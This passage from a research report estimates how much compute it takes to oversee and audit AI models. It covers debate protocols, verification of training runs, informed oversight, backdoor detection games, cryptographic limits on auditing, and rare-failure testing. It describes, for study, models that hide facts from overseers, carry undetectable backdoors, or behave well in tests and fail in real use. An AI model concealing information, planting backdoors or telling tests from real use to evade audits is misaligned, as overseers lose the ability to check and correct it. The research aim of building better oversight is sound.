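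Debate avoids the problem by adding a second prover. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one wins. Suppose debater A claims that a procedure of a million steps ends in "yes". A states what the procedure's memory contained halfway through. Debater B picks the half that it says contains a mistake, A states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after 20 rounds, only a single step remains for the judge to check. An honest B can always pick a false half if A's claim is false, and A can always answer correctly if the claim is true.

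Irving and his colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE through debate, and their result still holds when steps depend on an oracle. However, they assumed debaters with unlimited compute, and an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to work out what to say.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for a large class of problems. For a procedure of T steps, its honest debater needs on the order of T × log T steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited compute. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, regardless of T. In the simplest version, debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This version uses cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies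 of a debater that can't coordinate their answers. Without cross-examination, the judge's time grows roughly in proportion to the procedure's memory use. The best single-prover method known at the time needed roughly the square of that memory, and didn't work with an oracle.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version lets judgements vary at random. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, A might exclude one study and estimate that three quarters of readers would find a clear flaw in it. If B disputes this, the judge asks human raters and compares the share who see a flaw with A's estimate. The number of raters grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final result reacts to small changes in the individual judgements. This number is constant in the mathematical sense but can be enormous. Taken literally, the published protocol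 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K is 1. People writing such proofs rarely try to keep the constants small, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the human work would be practical.

The 2023 protocols also require an argument that a person could in principle have checked from start to finish. Nayebi notes that this excludes computations with no record of reasonable length that a person could check, and that the human judge has to be correct and unbiased. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

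### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Longer arguments are impractical to write out in full, so the debaters have to break a claim into smaller ones and examine only a few. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime and splits this into a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the smaller claims must be false. B would have to find a factor to identify a false claim, and no known method can do that for a well-chosen number of this size on ordinary computers. B knows that A's argument is wrong but can't point to the error. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments with human debaters.

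*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task. A, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones, but B, the estimator, only assigns each of them a probability of being true. A must then pick one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, B can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A can't show that any one of these estimates is wrong without finding the factor, so the trick no longer helps.

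In the theorem, the estimator B need not use much more compute than the prover A. The proof constructs B by repeatedly playing A against itself, which works only once A's strategy is fixed. So although the judge can be weak, the estimator needs roughly the prover's resources. Together, the prover and estimator use at least about twice the compute of the prover alone.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A long chain of claims that must all be exactly right may not be stable. B can still defeat false arguments without stability, so the protocol becomes less useful but no less safe. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired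 the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

All of this describes what ideal players can do. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces honest debaters and whether weak judges then reach better answers. The experiments so far have shown some promise.

### A single prover and a human judge

Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities, or that one of them will reliably be truthful, so they return to a single prover. But Alessandro Chiesa and two colleagues proved in 2025 that no interactive proof covers all computations that use an oracle. For example, if the result depends on every one of 100,000 human judgements being correct, a verifier has to check them all.

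Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. If up to 1% of the judgements can change safely, the verifier only has to rule out an error rate above 1%. A random sample of 300 judgements would miss an error rate of 1% only about 5% of the time, whether the total is ten thousand or ten million. Their protocols must also handle a prover that lies about which questions the computation asked, but the number of judgements the verifier needs still depends on the tolerated error rate rather than the total. In one version, it is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of judgements that can change safely. That version is secure only against provers with realistic amounts of compute, which is a reasonable limitation for an AI system.

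A conclusion that rests on fallible judgements should ideally be robust to errors in them. Robustness is least likely where one overlooked detail can cause a disaster, such as a single bad clause in a contract or one lethal dose among millions of answers.

The other protocol covers oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial, and needs only one query. Any database can be converted into such an oracle, but the verifier may then need the oracle's value at a point that matches no database entry. Computing that value from scratch can take a pass through the whole database.

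### Measured costs of checking how a model was trained

Proofs about training can establish facts that behavioural tests can't, such as whether a developer used the data it declared. Another way to check is to retrain the model, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this would need to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. The retrained weights also wouldn't match the originals exactly, even if the developer was honest, because of differences in how hardware rounds numbers.

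In their alternative, the developer hands over the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A model temporarily memorises text it has just seen, so its error on a batch of data drops most at the checkpoint that follows that batch. A verifier can test for this pattern on a small sample of the data. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and testing 1% of the data. The new tests took 1.3% of the original training compute. The verifier's compute grows no faster than training compute, so the ratio of the first to the second need not rise for larger models.

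That figure excludes retraining suspicious stretches, which is the only way to catch some kinds of cheating. The memorisation tests did not detect a developer who secretly added data, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Even with retraining, the method misses additions that are small but large enough to plant a backdoor.

In later systems, the verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces of the training. If a developer faked a share s of the pieces and the verifier checks k of them, the developer has at most a (1 − s)^k chance of escaping detection. When s is 10%, 29 checks catch the developer at least 95% of the time, however long the training lasted. Rare tampering is much harder to find. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *REPLAYAUDIT* that ten random checks on a 200-step run have only a 5% chance of hitting a single altered step.

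In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found that verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining. Most of that time went to a reference run, a full training run by the verifier that provided a baseline for statistical tests. Repeating ten pieces of the training took less than 1.5 seconds. For one network with 300,000 parameters, retraining took 24.8 seconds and the whole verification took 51.6 seconds, of which the repeated pieces took 0.38 seconds.

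The repeated pieces also caught nearly all the cheating. Without the statistical tests, they did equally well on two of the three network types and slightly better on the third. Nguyen and colleagues still needed the reference run to set the tolerance for rounding errors. They tested networks of at most 500,000 parameters, so the high ratio is weak evidence about large language models. Even with both methods, 31% to 47% of runs with a faked final tenth escaped detection, because ten checks often missed the faked part.

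Xia and colleagues audited the fine-tuning of larger models. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, and in this case they trained only a small set of added weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 training steps took 363 seconds. The audit, which stopped when it caught a false record, took about 145 seconds, or 40% as long. Checking a step means replaying every step since the last checkpoint, so eight checks required 34 steps of training.

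An auditor can save time by checking suspicious-looking steps first, but only if the cheating makes those steps stand out. On a smaller model, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where a dishonest provider changed the size of the training updates. When the provider skipped updates, the skipped steps did not stand out, and the method took 38% longer than an equally effective audit of randomly chosen steps. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using knowledge of the cheating that a real auditor wouldn't have.

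Verification also slows the provider's training. The provider and verifier must get bit-for-bit identical results, and the settings that ensure this, together with the record-keeping, made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower. The slowdown affects the whole of training, even if the verifier later checks only a few steps.

### Checking a model that the verifier may not see

Companies rarely want to hand their weights to a customer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore check training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's owner. Their system, AFTUNE, divides training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, and the provider records fingerprints of the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer picks blocks at random, and the protected area repeats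 them and reports only whether the results match the fingerprints.

Recording slowed training by 11% to 36% for two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Checking one block of the larger model took 30 to 122 seconds, while the training that Jin and colleagues measured took 115 seconds in total. The check ran on an ordinary processor, which is much slower than the GPUs used for training, so these times overstate the check's share of the compute.

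AFTUNE can check runs of a finished model in the same way. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, rounding errors were so large that an attacker could hide changes within the check's tolerance. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the check worked.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no protected hardware. They convince a verifier that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else, so a company can keep its weights secret. The verifier can do little computation, but the prover must do far more. Jin and colleagues report that leading systems add an overhead of thousands of times the computation needed to run the model, and take up to 15 minutes for one token from a 13-billion-parameter model. The overhead is prohibitive for full training runs, and one system they describe covers only fine-tuning with a small set of added weights.

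Whether such an audit takes more compute than the model depends on whose compute we count. A regulator that receives the proof may need much less compute than one run of the model. The company and regulator together need thousands of times as much as one run. That much compute might be acceptable for a few important answers, but not for every answer a popular model gives.

### Correct computation and acceptable behaviour

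A perfect proof of training shows that a certain procedure, applied to certain data, produced certain weights, but not that the model is safe. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data from what their audit can catch, so a provider that declares poisoned data and trains on it exactly as agreed will pass. Similarly, a proof that a model with these weights produced an answer does not show that the answer is good.

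In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson makes the same point about IP = PSPACE and related theorems. They require a mathematical statement of what the verifier wants to check, and nobody knows how to write one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suggests that finding one may be most of the problem, though he still hopes the theorems will be useful.

A developer could specify exactly what its model must never do, such as recommend a lethal dose, and still have no idea how to prove that the model never does it. With enough compute, the developer could prove that it ran the model on an agreed set of questions and counted the lethal answers correctly. An outside auditor could check that proof with much less compute than the tests took, but the proof would cover only those questions.

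## Whether an overseer must know as much as the model it oversees

When nobody can state exactly what good behaviour is, somebody has to judge it, and the judge can be wrong. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, has written a series of essays about a judge, which he calls an overseer, whose scores also train the model. His argument suggests that a safe overseer must know everything the model knows about its own actions, which seems to require an overseer at least as capable as the model.

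"Knowing" here refers only to behaviour. If a chess program moves its queen away whenever the queen is under attack, we can say that it knows about the attack, whatever happens inside it.

### The argument from what the model knows

The argument has five steps:

1. Training on an overseer's scores favours actions that the overseer approves of, which are not always good actions.
2. Suppose the model knows a fact that makes some action harmful, and the overseer can't discover it. The overseer will score the action as if the fact did not exist.
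3. If the harmful action also has an advantage that the overseer can see, it gets a higher score than the harmless one, so training favours it.
4. The scores are therefore safe only if the overseer can discover every fact that the model knows and that bears on its action.
5. Discovering all of this takes at least as much capability as the model has.

A model that protects a company's network might repair a weakness properly, or it might apply a quick fix that opens another weakness elsewhere. If the overseer can't see the new weakness, the quick fix scores higher because it looks just as good and is finished sooner.

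The first three steps are hard to dispute for a model trained in this way. Step 4 requires less than it may seem, since the overseer of a network-security model doesn't need to know the French the model picked up in training. Step 5 is the weak one, because one system can know more than another without being more capable, or the reverse.

In *Informed oversight*, Christiano considers a strong agent B that scores a weaker agent A's actions by estimating their true value. The scores are safe if A cannot predict where they are too high or too low. He argues that this is difficult to achieve even when B is smarter. For example, A might be asked for an original drawing and instead copy one of a billion pictures on the internet. If B sees only the drawing, it may have to search all billion pictures to find the source. But B needs only one comparison if it can see which file A opened, and a much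 weaker overseer could make that comparison. Access to the model's work can therefore save the overseer a great deal of compute.

Another way to get this information is to reward the model for explaining its actions. The score would be the overseer's opinion of the action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two parts conflict when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion. If admitting the copying earns a one-point bonus but lowers the overseer's opinion by five points, training rewards the model for keeping quiet.

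*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* drops the requirement that the overseer know everything. It needs only a method that sometimes detects a forbidden action, and a penalty that grows as detection becomes less likely. If copying a drawing gains at most one point and the overseer catches 1% of copies, a penalty of more than 100 points makes copying lose points on average. However, a model can learn only from penalties it receives. If the overseer catches one copy in a million, a training run with 100,000 copied drawings will probably contain no penalty.

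The whole argument also assumes that the developer trains the model on the overseer's scores, which steers the model towards the overseer's mistakes. An auditor who examines a finished model does not steer it this way if the findings never affect its training. But the same problem arises if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes the audit.

### An overseer made of earlier models

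Christiano accepts that the overseer should know more than the model and proposes building one out of AI systems. A person can oversee the first model alone because it is weak. To train each later model, the person gets help from many copies of the previous one. Christiano imagines spending several hours on a decision that took the model a minute, and asking hundreds of questions to assistants that are roughly as capable as the model.

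This makes the run ratio large but keeps it from growing. If the overseer makes 200 queries to assistants the same size as the model, and each query is as long as the run being judged, the run ratio is 200. If the assistants have half as many parameters, it is 100. The ratio stays the same for a later model a thousand times larger if the overseer still needs only 200 queries and its assistants have grown in proportion. If each generation takes ten times the compute of the last, overseeing all the previous ones adds only about 11% to the compute for overseeing the newest.

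The training ratio can still be small, because the overseer is needed only during training, and spot checks can reduce its compute further. If one in a thousand training tokens belongs to an action that the overseer judges, a run ratio of 200 adds about 7% to the training compute. The person's time is a tighter limit, since 10,000 judgements at three hours each would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

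None of this helps if a team of weaker assistants can't work out what a stronger model knows, however many questions they ask each other.

### When an overseer knows enough

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tries to define what such a team would have to achieve. Suppose a model says that there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and its overseer says 30%. If hearing both forecasts would move us to 50%, we must think that the model knows something the overseer has missed. The overseer *dominates* the model if we would stay at 30%, and would side with it in the same way on every other question. In symbols, for every bounded quantity X:

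E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E stands for our expectations, E₁ for the overseer's, and E₂ for the model's. Φ is any sufficiently simple fact about what the overseer and the model believe. The equation means that whichever such fact we learn, we expect X to be what the overseer expects it to be.

No single overseer can dominate every model, because some model will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore defines universality as a property of a family of overseers. In a universal family, each model has an overseer that dominates it under every reasonable way of deciding what the model believes. He is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than their models, and compares them to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown.

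He gives a more definite target in the discussion below the essay. It concerns HCH, an imaginary organisation in which a person answers a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. He wants an HCH with a budget of k × n to dominate one with a budget of n, where k is a constant greater than 1. In this report's terms, the run ratio would be above one but would not rise as models grew. He gives no value for k, and the budget measures the size of the organisation, which may not be proportional to FLOP.

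An overseer could fairly easily know at least as much as some models do. For example, a model might play poker by reasoning from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the training data can check that the rules explain what happened in past games, conclude that they are probably true, and reason from them to the same conclusions as the model. This takes the overseer about as much work as it took the model.

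A harder case is a model that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers, one of which is the forecast. The other entries probably contain information about the world, because the forecasts are good, but they have no labels. The overseer has to search for an interpretation that fits both the table and known facts. Christiano hopes that this search would not be much harder than the search that found the model. Even if he is right, the overseer could need about as much compute as training did, so the training ratio might be one or more while the run ratio is modest.

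Christiano thinks none of the candidate overseers in the essay would be universal without additional mechanisms, and he worries most about models that work well for no reason anyone can explain. The definition of universality also depends on who is judging. It implies that we don't expect the model to deceive the overseer, which is weaker than showing that the model can't.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

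Christiano's optimism about overseers rests partly on the view that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that factoring a large number is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anybody can quickly see whether the site works.

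John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such examples are misleading. Factoring is in NP, so its answers are quick to check by definition. Most things people want from one another are not problems of this kind. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse. The manufacturer has little reason to fix it because buyers don't notice. He and Christiano have argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow cold air at whoever stands in front of them, but they also push indoor air out through the hose, and warm air leaks in to replace it.

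We can test both positions on Wei's website. If the fault is that photographs don't load, a visitor finds it in seconds, and checking takes a tiny fraction of the work of building the site. If the fault is a security hole that exposes private messages to anybody who sends one unusual request, the site looks perfect. To rule out every such hole, a checker has to follow every route a request can take to the messages. The programmers could have stuck to designs they knew to be safe, but the checker has to deal with whatever they wrote. Checking can then take as much work as writing the code, or more.

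A second AI system can sometimes reveal a hidden fault. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike observes that he can decide whether something is a bug much more easily if a language model has pointed to it than if he has to find it himself. This reduces the human work, but the second model still has to do the searching. If it reports nothing, the person can trust that result only as far as the model's record of finding such bugs justifies.

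People who side with Christiano reply that a hidden fault doesn't refute him, because his argument requires only that finding faults be easier than designing something better. That can be true of a refrigerator even when its faults are hard to find. The air conditioner example supports them, since a thermometer on the far side of the room would show the problem. But more compute would not have helped the buyer, who didn't know what to measure. Wentworth also points out that a system is unsafe to rely on if nobody can check one essential property, even if a thousand others are easy to check. His objection is strongest when an overseer must verify that no input causes failure, and weakest when it must check a single output with an agreed test.

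### A game about backdoors

These arguments define "knowing" and "checking" only loosely. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a case precise enough to prove theorems about. An attacker plants a backdoor in a model, and a defender who can read the whole model has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. The models are functions that output 0 or 1, and both the original and the backdoored version must belong to an agreed class of functions.

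1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

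A defender can win half the time by guessing. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception at the trigger and produce f* by moving the exception elsewhere. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one exception and could only guess which it was.

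For a defender with unlimited compute, the result depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, the class of functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it has a VC dimension of 1, because some threshold gives any single number either output, but no threshold gives 1 for a number and 0 for a larger one.

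Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is the larger of one half and 1 minus an amount proportional to d × ε. A flexible class helps the attacker. If the distribution consists only of d inputs that can take any pattern of answers, the attacker can change the answer on the trigger alone. This affects a share 1/d of inputs, and the defender cannot detect it. If ε is much smaller than 1/d, any function that satisfies the attacker's constraint must be an unusual member of its class, which the defender can exploit.

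The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs and learns a replacement from the results. It then compares the replacement's prediction on the input in question with the suspect function's answer. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses every input where the backdoor changed the answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

With d = 1,000 and ε = one in ten million, the bounds in the proof allow samples of about two million inputs. With a thousand votes, the defender then has more than a 99.5% chance of winning. The samples alone require about two billion runs of the suspect function, and the prediction method also takes exponential time. These bounds are probably loose, but examining one input this way clearly takes a lot of compute.

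### Defending without relearning the model

A defender with limited compute needs a faster way to learn. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from random examples. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use this algorithm for each vote. For 99% confidence, their proof uses more than 900 votes, each from a newly learned model. If each took as much compute to train as the original, the training ratio would be over 900, though the same models could vote on later inputs.

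Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. Decision trees are the clearest natural example. They check one bit of the input at a time until they reach a leaf that contains the answer. The defender counts the checks and flags the input if there were too many.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, every input is equally likely, and ε is 1 in 2^60. The original tree and the altered one give different answers at the trigger, and also on every input that matches it on the bits either tree checks there. If the trees check k bits between them, at least 1 in 2^k of all inputs match. These inputs can make up at most 1 in 2^60 of the total, so k must be at least 60, and at least one tree must check 30 or more bits. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree, because there are only 1,000 leaves and each one that deep receives at most 1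 in 2^30 of the inputs. A long path is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor.

The defender's running time is proportional to the time needed to evaluate one tree on one input. The defender needs no samples and never learns how the tree behaves on other inputs. The run ratio is about one, or close to zero if somebody was going to evaluate the tree anyway. The proof requires inputs to be uniformly distributed and the backdoor to be very rare, which rules out many realistic cases. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that an overseer must always reproduce the model's knowledge.

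Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it examines how a function reached its answer. Such defences are hard to extend beyond trees. For logical formulas, a defence could look for gates receiving a combination of inputs that is rare in normal use. But Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input to the formula, in which every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time, so this check would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula first would expose it, but nobody has shown how to do this in general. Whether all formulas of reasonable size are efficiently defendable is an open question.

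Christiano and colleagues study this game because a model might behave well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. Such a model resembles f*, and an input on which it misbehaves resembles the trigger. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nothing makes the misbehaviour occur on a randomly chosen input. They also distrust defences that relearn the model, because a similar learning process produced the problem.

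### What cryptography rules out

Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no auditor with realistic compute can detect from the model alone, even with full access to the weights. Christiano and colleagues assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (which hides differences between programs that behave identically) both exist. They prove that no polynomial-time defender can then do noticeably better than guessing in their game when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one-way functions and time-lock puzzles (which take a set amount of computation to solve) exist. It proves that, for some models,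 no filter can reliably recognise harmful prompts if it sees only the prompts and runs much faster than the model.

The result about filters comes closest to showing that an auditor needs as much compute as the model. The results about backdoors are worse for the auditor, because even one with many times the model's compute would fail. All three results are worst-case claims about models that somebody could build. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their example, although it might well produce a model that is obscure in a less formal sense.

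An auditor can also avoid these limits by changing the task or getting more information. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a defender can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it, if the model's behaviour meets a smoothness condition. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals, since their theorem covers only filters without that access.

An auditor who watches training may learn what is hidden in the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues note that in their example, a defender who knew the secret information used to build the function would easily recognise the trigger. When training itself has produced the bad behaviour, the training data and intermediate versions of the weights might help an auditor in the same way. This idea is behind later plans at the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work.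 The developer has to save the data and weights during training, and if the developer planted the backdoor, the auditor must also check that these records are genuine.

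## How many test runs a failure rate requires

An auditor can estimate how often a model fails by running it many times and counting the failures, even when nobody can tell from its weights what it will do. Elementary statistics gives the number of runs required. Supporting a claim about an average takes few runs, but supporting a claim that a popular model will almost never fail can take more runs than the model will have in actual use.

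### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its runs. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, we look for the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- n × p ≈ 3, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

If n runs show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After a million runs without a failure, for example, the rate is below about three in a million. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the auditor sees one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

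A test that finds no failures is therefore compatible with quite a high failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The true rate on those tasks could still be about one in 930.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. About 300,000 runs without a failure show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an auditor needs ten million runs to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

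### From a test to a deployment

Suppose people will run the model K times while it is in service. To show that the failure rate is below one in K, an auditor needs about 3K test runs without a failure. If test runs are as long as real ones, they take about three times as much compute as all deployed use. Like the training ratio, this ratio does not depend on the model's size.

Even a failure rate of one in K leaves a lot of risk, because we expect one failure over the deployment and the chance of at least one is about 63%. To bring the expected number of failures down to 0.01, the auditor has to show a rate below one in 100K, which takes about 300K clean runs.

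For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with 100 million runs a day for a year, K is 36.5 billion:

| Claim | Clean test runs | Deployment ratio | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in ten million runs | 30 million | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Less than one failure expected in the year | 110 billion | 3 | 2.4 |
| Less than 0.01 failures expected in the year | 11 trillion | 300 | about 240 |

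Testing the claim in the top row takes very little compute, but a model that meets it could still fail up to 3,650 times a year. That rate may be acceptable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a lethal dose.

The number of test runs an audit needs depends on what the developer wants to claim. Supporting a claim about a given failure rate takes the same number of runs however large the model is, so the training ratio falls as developers train on more data. If the developer instead wants to claim a given total number of failures, the audit needs more runs as more people use the model.

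Runs in service also count as evidence if somebody checks them. After n clean runs, we can expect at most about three failures in the next n. A developer who doubles the number of users at each stage of a release can therefore keep the expected failures per stage low, but the limit never falls below about three.

### What the rule assumes

The test runs must come from the same distribution as the real ones, because even small differences can change the failure rate greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" about once in a million tries. For the rewording with the highest estimate, "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently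 spread?", the rate was 19%.

The runs must also be independent. Kim and colleagues gave models school maths problems made from templates whose names and numbers could be changed. On a template about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction in the problem was 2/7. An auditor who runs each of a thousand prompts a thousand times has a million runs, but only a thousand chances to include a fraction like that.

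A person or program must also recognise each failure. If this detector misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to about 6/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of runs will reveal that kind. A detector that wrongly flags one answer in a thousand will also produce a thousand false alarms in a million clean runs, and a person has to review them.

More test runs don't help against a model that can tell tests from real use, since it could pass a million tests and then fail in every real run. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which, after a fairness audit, a company replaces its model with one that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The paper proves that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the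 questions does better than choosing at random. In that case, the answers the auditor has seen don't limit the model's answers to other questions. Checking a random sample of real runs avoids the problem if the model can't tell which runs somebody will check.

### Sampling where failures are common

An auditor can often use far fewer runs by making the model fail more often. In importance sampling, the auditor draws outputs from an altered model, called the proposal, and corrects for the alteration by counting each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x and q(x) is the probability that the proposal does.

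Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 runs and the proposal fails once in five. If the proposal makes every failing output 20,000 times more likely, each failure counts as 1/20,000 of a failure. In 500 runs the auditor sees about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × (1/20,000) / 500, or one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about ten million runs to collect 100 failures.

Real proposals raise the probability of some failures more than others. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a second kind, which the proposal produces no more often than the original does. The 500 runs will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, with nothing in the data to show the error. The method is right on average only because one of these missing failures very occasionally turns up with an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via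 Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem gets worse with long outputs. An output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small mismatches multiply.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering the model, which meant taking the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless examples and adding it to the activations during a run. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling roughly reproduced the failure rates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 runs. The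 saving in FLOP is smaller, since the original model also has to process each output to calculate its probability.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, they report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, counting the compute for retraining. If the deployment claim saw a similar gain, the 3K runs would shrink to less than 0.4% of deployed use. But these events were the appearance of particular tokens, which a program can detect without error. On GPT-2, a model of about 120 million parameters, 95% of the estimates for events below one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, but much too imprecise for an auditor whose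 limit is close to the estimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues make rare failures common by using the difference between a model before and after safety training. If the training made a failure rarer, they reverse its effect on the model's token probabilities and push them past their values before the training. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model completes a function that compares two secret codes, and it fails if it writes a comparison whose running time leaks information. Two thousand ordinary runs usually show no failures, but 1,024 runs with the shifted probabilities produced 124.

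The auditor then has to estimate the real failure rate from the amplified one. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the amount of amplification, and assume that this slope stays the same down to zero amplification. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled runs and a scan that needs no labels, the method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000. It did less well on longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways that amplification doesn't always reveal.

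An auditor can also leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts the sampling budget to half-finished outputs that look more likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activations.

### Searching for the inputs that cause failures

All of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. A deployed model receives many different prompts, and the auditor may not know which ones are dangerous.

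Kim and colleagues search for failures in rounds. The auditor starts by drawing maths problems at random, notes which names and numbers turn up in the failures, and draws those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, importance weights correct for the skewed selection. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. That result used a majority vote over 16 answers to each problem, which removes random slips and leaves the mistakes the model makes every time. With a vote over four answers, the method gave almost no gain on the same template. Most of the other gains were between one- and 20-fold.

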